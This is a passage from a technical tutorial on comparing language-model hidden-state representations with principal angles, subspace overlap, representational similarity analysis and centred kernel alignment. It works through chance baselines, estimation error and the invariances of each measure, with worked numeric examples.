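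The first step, orthonormalizing the bases, is easy to forget. Principal components are already orthonormal, but probe weights and GCCA weights usually aren't, and without orthonormal columns the singular values depend on the columns' lengths as well as the angles between the subspaces. Very small angles are hard to recover from their cosines, because the cosine hardly changes near zero. An angle of 0.01 degrees has a cosine of about 1 − 0.000000015, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. For such angles, Björck and Golub compute the sines instead, as the singular values of $(I - UU^\top)V$.

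### Two planes in three dimensions

Let one plane contain the axes $e_1$ = (1, 0, 0) and $e_2$ = (0, 1, 0), and let the other contain $e_1$ and (0, ½, √3/2). Both bases are orthonormal already, so

$$U^\top V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 1 and ½, and the angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The mean cosine is 0.75. Subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine,

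$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k} \lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2$$

which here is (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625. Overlap has a concrete meaning: if we pick a unit vector at random from the smaller subspace and project it onto the larger one, this is the share of its squared length that survives on average.

The example's score of 0.625 is slightly below the average for random planes. Any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share a line, so the first angle is always zero. For randomly oriented planes, the cosine of the second angle is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its mean square is 1/3. Random planes therefore have an average overlap of (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3. The example's mean cosine of 0.75 is exactly the average for random planes. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) gives a formula for the distribution of the largest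 angle between random subspaces. Here the median is 60 degrees, the same as the second angle in the example.

### The chance baseline

The same reasoning gives a baseline for any dimensions. Write the overlap with projectors, $P_U = UU^\top$ and $P_V = VV^\top$:

$$\frac{1}{k} \lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2 = \frac{1}{k} \operatorname{tr}(P_U P_V)$$

Now let 𝒱 be a random m-dimensional subspace with no preferred direction. Its average projector must treat all directions alike, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix. Every projector onto m dimensions has trace m, so that multiple is m/d. Substituting,

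$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{1}{k} \operatorname{tr}\!\left(P_U \cdot \frac{m}{d} I\right) = \frac{1}{k} \cdot k \cdot \frac{m}{d} = \frac{m}{d}$$

The smaller dimension cancels out, so the baseline is the larger dimension divided by d. This holds even if only one of the subspaces is random. For the two planes, the baseline is again 2/3. With 4,096 activations, it is 0.0024 for two ten-dimensional subspaces and 0.12 if one of them has 500 dimensions instead.

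Overlaps between random subspaces cluster tightly around this value. When both subspaces have k dimensions and k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation is roughly √2/d. For two ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, an overlap of 0.01 is more than twenty standard deviations above chance.

For large subspaces, correcting for the chance baseline can reverse a comparison between models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each hidden state from a few learned directions, with five random seeds and measured how well the span of one cluster of directions agreed between seeds. The last column below rescales the overlap as (overlap − baseline)/(1 − baseline), so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1.

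| Model | Dimensions in cluster | Overlap | Baseline | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |

GPT-2 has the highest raw overlap of these four models and the lowest rescaled overlap. Its hidden states have only 768 activations, so any two 455-dimensional subspaces must share at least 142 dimensions. Dividing raw overlap by the baseline gives a third ranking, with Pythia-6.9B first at 9.4 times chance. A small baseline inflates this ratio, so a score "hundreds of times above chance" may come from a small subspace in a large model.

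### One number from several angles

Researchers summarise the principal angles in at least five ways, and the choice can change which of two pairs of subspaces appears more similar. In a made-up example with three-dimensional subspaces, the first pair shares two directions exactly and is orthogonal in the third, so its principal angles are 0, 0 and 90 degrees. In the second pair, all three angles are 40 degrees.

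| Summary | Pair 1 (0°, 0°, 90°) | Pair 2 (40°, 40°, 40°) | Closer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.67 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Mean angle | 30° | 40° | 1 |
| Median angle | 0° | 40° | 1 |
| Largest angle | 90° | 40° | 2 |

Papers use all five of these summaries. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines of the principal angles between subspaces in which a Llama model represents the parts of a sum. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) average the squared cosines in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. Park, Lee and Shim (2026) report the mean angle for text encoders in image generators in *Keep It CALM*. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) report the median angle between translation models in *One Model to Translate Them All?*. The noisy-data paper that credits Jordan uses the largest angle.

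Which pair is closer depends on the use. In pair 1, a frozen probe loses nothing if it reads one of the shared directions and everything if it reads the third. In pair 2, every direction keeps 59% of its squared length. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) similarly finds that the error rate in assigning signals to subspaces depends more on the individual angles than on their chordal distance, an aggregate that carries the same information as overlap. When k is small, a study can report all the angles.

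The summaries also have different chance levels. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared cosine averages 0.004, but the mean cosine is around 0.05. Angles are even harder to judge by eye. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), random low-rank subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions had a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees. Two three-dimensional subspaces in such a space whose principal angles are all 80 degrees would look almost perpendicular, yet their mean squared cosine of 0.03 is about 40 times the chance level.

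The overlap can also mislead when the subspaces have different dimensions. The line along $e_1$ lies inside the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$, so the only principal angle is zero and the overlap is 1. *Arithmetic in the Wild* notes that a perfect score on its mean cosine means either that the subspaces are identical or that the larger contains the smaller. Suppose that prompt A's hidden states vary along 10 directions, and prompt B's vary along the same 10 and 490 others. The overlap is 1, although 490 of prompt B's 500 directions are absent from prompt A. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by the larger dimension instead of the smaller would give 10/500 = 0.02. Reporting both dimensions beside the score is enough to keep readers from mistaking containment for identity.

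### Choosing the subspace

So far the subspaces have been given. In practice the researcher chooses them, usually in one of these ways:

- **A fixed number of principal components.** Both contexts have the same k, which rules out containment. But k = 10 may capture 90% of the variance in one context and 40% in another.
- **A fixed share of variance.** Xu and colleagues used 95%. The dimension then varies between contexts, and so does the baseline.
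- **Probe directions.** The multiple-choice study compares the spans of probe weights. These are directions that a classifier reads, and they may carry little variance.
- **Directions fitted across contexts.** GCCA weights are one example.

These choices can produce nearly unrelated subspaces from the same data. In the four-word example, the GCCA weights for the contrast between raisin and ukulele are (0.03, 0.04, 0.5). The line along these weights has an overlap of only 0.01 with the plane of prompt A's first two principal components.

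The number of dimensions needed to reach a variance threshold can itself be informative. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated together by five hidden, independent processes. The number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variance fell to about 10 during training, which matches a model that tracks each process separately in two dimensions. Tracking all their combinations jointly would have needed 135 dimensions.

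For principal components, overlap scores can mislead when k is too small or too large. With k = 1, two contexts can score 0 just because their first and second components have swapped order, as in the earlier quarter-turn example. With k = d, the overlap is 1 for any data. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, a neuroscience study that also had to choose k, used 15 components because the hypothesis under test was based on 10 to 12 dimensions, so a low score would be hard to attribute to keeping too few.

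Whatever the choice, overlap doesn't reflect how much variance each retained direction carries, because all the basis vectors have length 1. In the four-word example, prompt A's components have squared singular values of 400, 100 and 4. Suppose we keep two components per context. If another prompt's top two coincide with prompt A's first and third, the overlap is 0.5. The overlap is also 0.5 if they coincide with prompt A's second and third, even though they then leave out the direction that carries most of prompt A's variance.

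The motor cortex study uses an alternative, the alignment index, that separates these cases:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(U_B^\top \Sigma_A U_B)}{\operatorname{tr}(U_A^\top \Sigma_A U_A)}$$

Here $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance matrix of context A (not the diagonal matrix from the SVD), and the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the top k components of A and B, respectively. The index is the variance of A that B's components capture, divided by the most that any k directions could capture. It is 404/500 = 0.81 in the first case and 104/500 = 0.21 in the second. Swapping A and B can change the index, so a study should report both values.

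### Estimation error

Principal components are estimates from a finite number of items, and some are much less certain than others. Take two activations whose true variances are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, with no true correlation between them. A finite sample will show some accidental covariance c, which turns the first component by an angle θ, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

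For two uncorrelated variables with variances of 1.05 and 0.95, a typical chance covariance in a sample of 400 items is 0.05, which rotates the first principal component by 22.5 degrees. If the variances are 4 and 1, a typical chance covariance rotates it by only about 2 degrees, because the gap between the eigenvalues is larger. The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this result to any number of dimensions.

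The stability of the subspace depends on the gap in variance between the last component kept and the first one dropped. If components 1 and 2 have nearly equal variance, each is unstable on its own, but the plane they span may be well determined, so cutting at k = 2 would be fine while cutting at k = 1 would be a mistake. In language model representations, the eigenvalues often decline slowly over a long range, with no obvious place to cut.

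If two probe directions are nearly parallel, a small change in one can greatly rotate the plane they span. Björck and Golub show that the error in the angles between two subspaces grows with the condition number of each matrix whose columns span them, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.

Park and colleagues measured how large estimation error can get. For each of seven unsafe categories, such as violence and self-harm, they drew two disjoint sets of 5, 10 or 20 phrases and fitted a subspace to each set. The angles between the two subspaces for a category were large with few phrases and shrank as the sets grew. Even with the larger sets, the subspaces for unsafe categories were no more reproducible than those for benign ones. An angle between subspaces from two contexts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the angle between subspaces fitted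 to two samples from the same context.

### A study that varies the rank and resamples

Sharma and colleagues ran several of these checks when they compared five categories of requests that models refuse, including copyright violations and sexual content. They presented each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They then removed the two directions most correlated with the model's decision and kept the top two principal components of what was left. Averaged over the last 12 layers, the overlap between categories was 0.667 in Llama-3-8B, 0.266 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.332 in Mistral-7B, compared with a random baseline of about 0.0005.

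Removing the decision directions was meant to stop them from inflating the overlap. It lowered the average overlap in Llama, which was 0.833 before removal, but slightly raised it in the other two models, where it was 0.246 and 0.301. The paper's general claim that a shared decision signal dominates the raw overlap therefore fits only Llama.

To justify k = 2, the researchers tried one, two and three components in a single layer of Gemma. They projected each category's subspace out of the hidden states and measured the change in the log-odds of refusing:

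| Components | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

This is a reasonable argument for using two components in the intervention, though one component is the most selective. The argument has little bearing on overlap. The paper describes the overlap at k = 1 as high but gives no overlap scores for the different ranks, so readers can't tell how much the main results depend on k.

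The researchers varied the number of decision directions removed from one to four. Average overlap changed by less than 0.1 in each model, but the correlation between overlap and the effect of one category's removal on another fell from 0.54 to 0.02 in Llama and from 0.23 to −0.04 in Mistral. An analysis choice can evidently change how strongly a geometric score correlates with behaviour while barely changing the score itself.

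The resampling test is the most revealing. The researchers drew bootstrap samples of the training prompts (random draws with replacement), refitted the whole pipeline each time and measured how well a category's subspace agreed with itself. They call the subspaces highly reproducible because the scores are 707 to 1,464 times the random baseline. The paper doesn't set these scores beside the overlap between different categories at the same layer, but it reports both:

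| Model | Same category, resampled | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.538 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.306 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.306 |

In Mistral, a category's subspace resembles its own refitted version barely more than it resembles another category's. So an overlap of 0.306 can't show that the categories are distinct. They might share almost the same subspace, with estimation error producing most of the apparent difference. The estimates are probably unstable because the leading eigenvalues are poorly separated. The paper's appendix gives this as a reason not to use k = 1, but the bootstrap scores suggest that k = 2 doesn't fully solve the problem.

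### Why random subspaces are a weak control

The random baseline treats all directions as equally likely, but real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that a single activation accounted for 59% of the variance in a Qwen model and 32% in a Llama model. A direction like this is likely to appear among the top components for almost any text.

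If two contexts share only one such direction, their overlap with k = 2 is 0.5, about a thousand times the baseline of 2/4,096. The agreement is real, but it may be a property of the model unrelated to the items or the prompts. Exceeding this baseline therefore proves little, even by the factor of about 657 that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports for its persona subspaces.

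Using the full space to calculate chance overlap can also make an informative result look unremarkable. In Shai and colleagues' model, hidden states have 120 activations but vary in only about 10 dimensions. Two random planes would have an average overlap of 2/120 = 0.017 in the full space, but 2/10 = 0.2 within those 10 dimensions. Near-zero overlap between the planes for two processes is therefore informative when compared with 0.2, although it would look like chance when compared with 0.017.

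A better control draws random directions mainly from those along which activity varies most. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits steering vectors, draws random directions from the span of the top eight principal components as well as from the whole space. Neuroscientists often sample from the data's own covariance, so that high-variance directions are drawn more often. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* drew 10,000 random subspaces this way to test whether two phases of a movement used separate dimensions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* did the same with 1,000 ten-dimensional bases.

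Changing the control can remove most of an effect. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared models from different families and found an overlap of 0.698 between six-dimensional subspaces that describe how words are displaced. Shuffling the words gave a baseline of 0.025. Preserving how far each word moved and randomising only the direction raised the baseline to 0.636, which left about 9% of the original overlap above the baseline.

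*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that at one layer of Qwen2.5, a fitted 100-dimensional subspace captured 74.0% of the squared length of the differences between translations of the same problem, while a random subspace of the same size captured 2.8%. But ordinary principal components, computed without language labels, also captured a substantial share. The paper therefore concludes that capturing a large share doesn't by itself make a subspace specific to language.

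Covariance matching can also fail when one activation dominates the variance, because nearly every random direction drawn from the covariance then points along that activation and the baseline approaches 1. The calibration study found this in its Qwen and Llama models and recommends dividing each activation by its standard deviation before fitting. This fixes the control, but rescaling the axes changes the angles, so a high overlap in the standardised space doesn't guarantee a high overlap in the raw space, where a frozen probe or steering vector is applied.

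Park and colleagues used real reference groups instead of simulated subspaces. They compared their unsafe categories with unrelated benign categories, which should share little, and with groups of dog breeds, which should share a lot. The unsafe categories shared little, like the unrelated benign ones.

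## Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests claims about language models that concern only how items relate to one another, for example that raisin is closer to crepe than to ukulele under every prompt. It doesn't require fitting weights or comparing directions. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) devised the method in *Representational similarity analysis* to compare brain scans with computational models without knowing which unit of a model corresponded to which point in the brain. They compared tables of distances between items, which have the same rows and columns whether the activity comes from a brain or a model.

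For two prompts, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a distance between hidden states.
2. Compute it for every pair of items, which gives one representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) per prompt.
3. List the n(n−1)/2 entries above the diagonal of each RDM and correlate the two lists.

With Euclidean distance, the RDM for prompt A is:

| | Raisin | Crepe | Ukulele | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
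| Raisin | 0 | 10.2 | 20.1 | 22.4 |
| Crepe | 10.2 | 0 | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| Ukulele | 20.1 | 22.4 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Moon | 22.4 | 20.1 | 10.2 | 0 |

The correlation has to exclude the zeros on the diagonal because they are the same in every RDM. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) warns that including them creates agreement between unrelated data. Two unrelated RDMs with distances as spread out as these would correlate at about 0.73 if all 16 entries were included. With 1,000 items the correlation would be about 0.01, so the mistake matters mainly in studies with few items.

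### Choosing a distance

Euclidean distance depends on both the lengths and the directions of the hidden states. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, ignores length, so (1, 1) and (10, 10) are at distance zero. Correlation distance is the cosine distance after subtracting from each hidden state the average of its own activations. Because both cosine and correlation distance ignore length, two items that barely activate the network, and whose hidden states differ only by noise, can look as dissimilar as any other pair.

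Centring each context leaves Euclidean distances unchanged because the mean cancels. It can change cosines completely, as the four words show:

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine, raw | Cosine, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| raisin–crepe | 10.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| raisin–ukulele | 20.1 | 0.95 | −0.60 |
| raisin–moon | 22.4 | 0.70 | −0.98 |
| crepe–ukulele | 22.4 | 0.97 | −0.98 |
| crepe–moon | 20.1 | 0.86 | −0.60 |
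| ukulele–moon | 10.2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The four hidden states share a large mean, (20, 10, 5), which raises every raw cosine to about 0.70 or more. Crepe and ukulele have the highest raw cosine even though they lie on opposite sides of the mean. Crepe is the mean plus (10, 5, −1) and ukulele is the mean plus (−10, −5, −1), so both point in almost the same direction as the mean. The RDMs built from raw and centred cosines of the same four hidden states have a rank correlation of only 0.12.

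For this reason, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, centred the hidden states they recorded for 5,000 nouns in eight language models, subtracting the mean over the vocabulary before taking cosines. The correction has to come at that stage because, as *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) points out, rescaling an RDM linearly afterwards can't change a Pearson or Spearman correlation. That paper flags extreme cases, and it left out of its main claim one small Gemma model with an anisotropy (crowding of the vectors around a common direction) of 0.997.

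### Pearson or Spearman

RSA originally used Spearman's rank correlation. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations because a brain scanner may distort distances nonlinearly, leaving only their order trustworthy. It recommends Kendall's τ_A over Spearman's correlation when one of the RDMs is a hypothesis that predicts many equal distances, since Spearman's correlation favours such hypotheses. The argument for rank correlations is weaker for hidden states, which researchers can read off exactly.

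The choice between Spearman and Pearson correlation can matter a lot when a few distances change greatly. Prompt C's tenfold stretch, which lowered the Spearman correlation with prompt A's RDM to 0.5, lowers the Pearson correlation to −0.32. Pearson falls further because the raisin–crepe distance goes from half the length of the others to nearly the longest, while its rank only moves from shortest to middle. The two measures often agree on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of scene perception, repeated its analysis with Spearman instead of Pearson and got results that correlated at 0.99 with the originals across brain regions.

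### Centred kernel alignment

Machine learning researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which looks like a different method but is nearly the same one. Linear CKA starts from the n × n matrix $K = XX^\top$, where X is the centred data matrix. Each entry of K is the dot product of two items' hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity of the two contexts' matrices:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_A K_B)}{\lVert K_A \rVert_F \, \lVert K_B \rVert_F}$$

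It runs from 0 to 1. To see the relation to RSA, write the squared Euclidean distance between items i and j as

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

Subtracting row and column means from D removes the first two terms and leaves −2K. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two double-centred RDMs of squared Euclidean distances. Williams (2025) states this result in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* and extends it to nonlinear versions of CKA.

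Without centring, two RDMs can look similar even when the patterns behind them are uncorrelated. Suppose that one prompt's hidden states vary only by the food pattern (½, ½, −½, −½) and another's only by (½, −½, ½, −½). The two patterns are uncorrelated, and CKA is 0. The plain cosine similarity of the RDMs is 0.5, because distances are never negative and so any two RDMs tend to point in similar directions. The Pearson correlation is −0.5, but only because there are so few items. With many words for each combination of signs, it approaches 0, while the plain cosine stays at 0.5. Williams gives a smaller example, with three items in two dimensions, where the plain cosine can't go below about ⅓.

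This floor is easy to overlook. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses the plain cosine to compare two networks, one of which has so much high-dimensional noise that all its distances are nearly equal. The paper concludes that the score shrinks in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of items. But the expression it derives is the other network's mean distance divided by its root-mean-square distance, which doesn't generally shrink that way. For two tight clusters of equal size, this ratio is about 0.71 regardless of P.

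For prompts A and C, CKA is 0.28, Spearman RSA is 0.5 and Pearson RSA is −0.32. A reported RSA score is hard to interpret without knowing the distance, centring and correlation used to compute it. Agreement was closer in the scene perception study, where CKA and Pearson RSA correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, although CKA gave relatively more weight to regions dominated by a few components.

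### When one component dominates

The number of dimensions in a representation depends on how evenly they share the variance. The participation ratio is a common measure of this effective dimensionality:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of component k. Ten equal components give a PR of 10. Prompt A has three components, but their shares of 79%, 20% and 1% give a PR of 1.5.

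If a context has many items, and one component holds 90% of the variance while ten others hold 1% each, the PR is 1/(0.81 + 0.001) = 1.23. A squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences along the components. If the components are independent and roughly normal, each contributes to the variance of these distances in proportion to $\lambda_k^2$. The dominant component therefore accounts for 0.81/0.811, or 99.9%, of the variation in the RDM.

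Suppose a second context has the same spectrum. The table compares the results when the two contexts share only the dominant component and when they share only the ten small ones.

| Shared between contexts | RSA (Pearson, squared distances) | Mean squared canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| the dominant component only | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| the ten small components only | 0.001 | 0.91 |

CKA gives the same two values as RSA here. Both measures depend almost entirely on the 90% component, while canonical correlation weights all eleven components equally. Both pairs of scores are correct, but a study that reports only RSA could miss the loss of ten of the eleven dimensions.

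Real models can come close to this case. In the calibration study discussed earlier, a single activation accounted for 59% of the variance in a Qwen model. If the other 41% were spread evenly over 50 components, that activation would determine about 99% of the variation in squared distances. To see how much of the score depends on that activation, one can rebuild the RDMs after either dividing each activation by its standard deviation or removing the leading component from both contexts.

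Large variance is also an unreliable sign of what a network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used RSA to compare small networks trained to output features of varying difficulty. The similarity between networks' RDMs did not always match the similarity between what the networks had learned to compute. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can match in their essential features and still have a CKA below 1, because each can weight those features differently.

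Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied SVCCA and RSA to features that sparse autoencoders had learned from two Gemma-2 models of different sizes. After matching the features between models, they found a peak SVCCA score of 0.73 and a peak RSA score of 0.22. The gap may be partly because SVCCA does not weight the components it keeps by their strength, though the two scales are not comparable. Both measures were highest in the middle layers, so they are more consistent on where the models are similar than on how similar they are.

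### Categories in the items

A high RSA score can come from a single coarse distinction among the items. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 descriptions are of foods and 500 are not. Under both prompts, distances average 10 within a category and 20 between categories, with a standard deviation of 2 around each average. The variations around these averages are unrelated between the prompts. The category difference contributes a variance of 25 to the distances and these variations contribute 4, so the RDMs correlate at 25/29 ≈ 0.86.

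The correlation of 0.86 is good evidence that both prompts separate foods from other things, but it isn't evidence that raisin's neighbours among the foods stay the same. Within each category, the correlation would be about 0. A permutation test that shuffles all the items doesn't reveal this, because shuffling also destroys the categories and makes 0.86 look highly significant. Shuffling items only within their category keeps the null distribution centred near 0.86, so the test checks whether similarities within categories are preserved.

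Similarity among the inputs can have the same effect even without labelled categories. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found a CKA of 0.99 between two image networks with random weights, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. Similar images produced similar activations in both random networks. Adjusting for input similarity lowered the random pair's score to 0.43, well below the trained pair's adjusted score.

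Words that several descriptions share stay the same under every prompt and can raise the score, as description length can in GCCA. Running the same comparison on an untrained copy of the model would roughly indicate how much agreement the text alone produces.

### Distances are not independent

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) for 1,000 items contains 499,500 distances. If these were independent, a correlation of 0.01 between two RDMs would be seven standard errors above zero. But each item contributes to 999 distances, so if the hidden state for "raisin" moves, all of its distances may change together.

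Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) calculated the strength of this dependence in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*. When the true distances are zero and every item has the same independent noise, two squared distances that share an item have a correlation of 0.25. This is because the differences raisin − crepe and raisin − ukulele have a correlation of 0.5 in each activation, and squaring the differences squares the correlation. Distances with no item in common are uncorrelated.

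In earlier simulations, tests that ignored this dependence between errors in the distances chose the correct model 3 to 12% less often than an ideal test. The proposed remedy is to whiten the RDMs (transform the distances so that their errors are uncorrelated and equally large) before taking the cosine. With ordinary squared distances and independent, equal noise, this whitened cosine equals linear CKA.

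As with GCCA, a permutation test should shuffle the item labels of one RDM, so that each item's row and column move together. Shuffling individual cells destroys the dependence between cells that share an item and can make p-values too small, as Luke Chang explains in his course notes. But Chang considers the label shuffle too conservative for small samples.

Small samples also have too few orderings to produce a low p-value. The four words have 24 orderings, and four leave prompt A's RDM unchanged, so even a perfect match would have a p-value of 4/24, or 0.17. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven items, and their software requires 20.

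Researchers can bootstrap the items to estimate how much a score would vary with a different set of items. Some items then appear more than once, and the distance between copies of the same item is zero in both RDMs. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, drop these entries because they would inflate the correlation, just as the diagonal does. In simulations, this method gave a good estimate of the variability due to the choice of items.

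Schiekiera and colleagues estimated RSA from 500,000 of the roughly 12.5 million possible pairs of the 5,000 nouns in their vocabulary. Using fewer pairs saves computation, but the sample size that matters is still the number of nouns.

### Noise and cross-validated distances

A hidden state for one fixed text doesn't have the kind of measurement noise found in brain scans, but noise does arise when an item stands for something broader than one text. For example, in one analysis, Schiekiera and colleagues represented each noun by its average hidden state over 50 sentences, and a different 50 sentences would have given a slightly different average.

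Such noise makes squared distances too large on average. Even if two words had identical true averages, their estimated averages would differ, and a squared difference can't be negative. If the sentences are independent, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat d_{ij}^{\,2}] = d_{ij}^{\,2} + \frac{V_i}{M_i} + \frac{V_j}{M_j}$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of item i's hidden state across sentences, summed over activations, and $M_i$ is the number of sentences.

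Suppose V is 500 for every word and each average uses ten sentences. Every squared distance rises by 100, so raisin–crepe goes from 104 to 204 and raisin–ukulele from 404 to 504. This is harmless because adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change their Pearson or Spearman correlations. But if the researcher finds only one sentence containing "crepe", the expected squared distance for raisin–crepe becomes 104 + 50 + 500 = 654, which is larger than the 504 for raisin–ukulele, so ukulele seems closer to raisin than crepe does.

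Correlated noise also distorts the geometry. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no true differences between them, but with noise that correlated at 0.15 between neighbouring conditions. They then compared the fit of two models, one that grouped conditions 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Ordinary distances favoured the first model in about 77% of simulations, whereas an unbiased method should favour each model half the time.

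Cross-validated distances remove the bias. The researcher splits the sentences into two independent halves, computes the difference between the two items in each half, and takes the dot product of those differences:

$$\tilde d_{ij}^{\,2} = \left(x_i^{(1)} - x_j^{(1)}\right)^\top \left(x_i^{(2)} - x_j^{(2)}\right)$$

The errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so their product averages to zero. Suppose two words have the same true hidden state, and the estimated differences are (3, −1) in one half and (−1, 2) in the other. Their average, (1, 0.5), gives an ordinary squared distance of 1.25, while the cross-validated value is −5. Negative values balance the positive errors, so replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

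In the simulation with correlated noise, each model was selected exactly half the time with cross-validated distances. Cross-validation also makes the distances more variable. It doubles the part of the variance that comes from noise alone when the data are split into two partitions, but raises it by only about 11% with ten, when the distances are averaged over all pairs of different partitions. If the noise is independent and equal for all items, ordinary distances with a Pearson correlation can be the better choice.

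Cross-validation requires independent partitions. If "raisin" and "crepe" appear in the same recipe templates in both halves, cross-validation doesn't remove the effect of the templates. If the same sentences are used under both prompts, the two RDMs share some of their sampling errors and can correlate for that reason alone. A researcher can avoid this by using different sentences for each prompt.

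## Which changes each measure detects and which it ignores

Canonical correlation, RSA and subspace overlap ignore different changes to a representation, so a perfect score means something different for each measure. A researcher who computes all three can often narrow down what happened between two contexts, but some changes that can break a probe are invisible to all three.

### The invariances

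A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to one context's hidden states never changes the score. The table covers the standard transformations in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, plus reordering the items. Its entries apply to canonical correlation without truncation or a ridge term, RSA on Euclidean distances, and overlap between subspaces that contain all of each context's variance.

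| Change to one context | Canonical correlation | RSA | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to every item | same | same | same |
| Multiply every activation by one positive number | same | same | same |
| Reorder the activations | same | same | can change |
| Rotate or reflect the hidden states | same | same | can change |
| Apply any other invertible linear map | same | can change | can change |
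| Reorder the items | can change | can change | same |

Subspace overlap can change when two activations swap places, because it relies on shared coordinates. It stays the same under any linear map that leaves the subspace unchanged, such as a stretch along a direction within it.

Variants of a measure can have different invariances. Stretching a representation can change its SVCCA score, because it affects which components remain after truncation. Even a rotation can change the PWCCA score, because PWCCA's weights are sums of absolute values over individual activations. RSA with correlation distance isn't invariant to rotations either, since it subtracts each hidden state's average activation and a rotation changes that average.

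Researchers disagree about which changes a measure should ignore. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, the inventors of SVCCA wanted invariance to every invertible linear map, because a network's next linear layer could undo it. The researchers who popularised CKA objected that training itself is not invariant to such maps, and preferred invariance to rotations only. Both arguments are about separately trained networks, whose later layers have adapted to their own activations. When only the prompt changes, the later layers keep the same weights and are not retrained to compensate even for a rotation. Measures with these invariances are therefore better suited to testing whether information is still available than whether the model will use it in the same way.

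### Five changes to four items

Suppose the four words from earlier have simpler hidden states, with four activations each:

| Item | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| raisin | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| crepe | (2, −1, 0, 0) |
| ukulele | (−2, 1, 0, 0) |
| moon | (−2, −1, 0, 0) |

The mean is already zero. The first activation separates the foods from the other two words, and all the variance lies in the plane of the first two activations. Raisin is 2 away from crepe, 4 from ukulele and about 4.5 from moon.

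The next table compares this context with a second one that differs by a single change. The overlap uses two components per context.

| Change | Mean canonical correlation | Spearman RSA | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the items to dimensions three and four | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stretch the second axis fourfold | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Swap raisin and crepe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reverse the sign of the first axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
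| Add a constant vector, then centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the items to a new plane turns raisin into (0, 0, 2, 1). The distances between items and the patterns over items stay the same, but the new plane is orthogonal to the old one, so only the subspace overlap falls.

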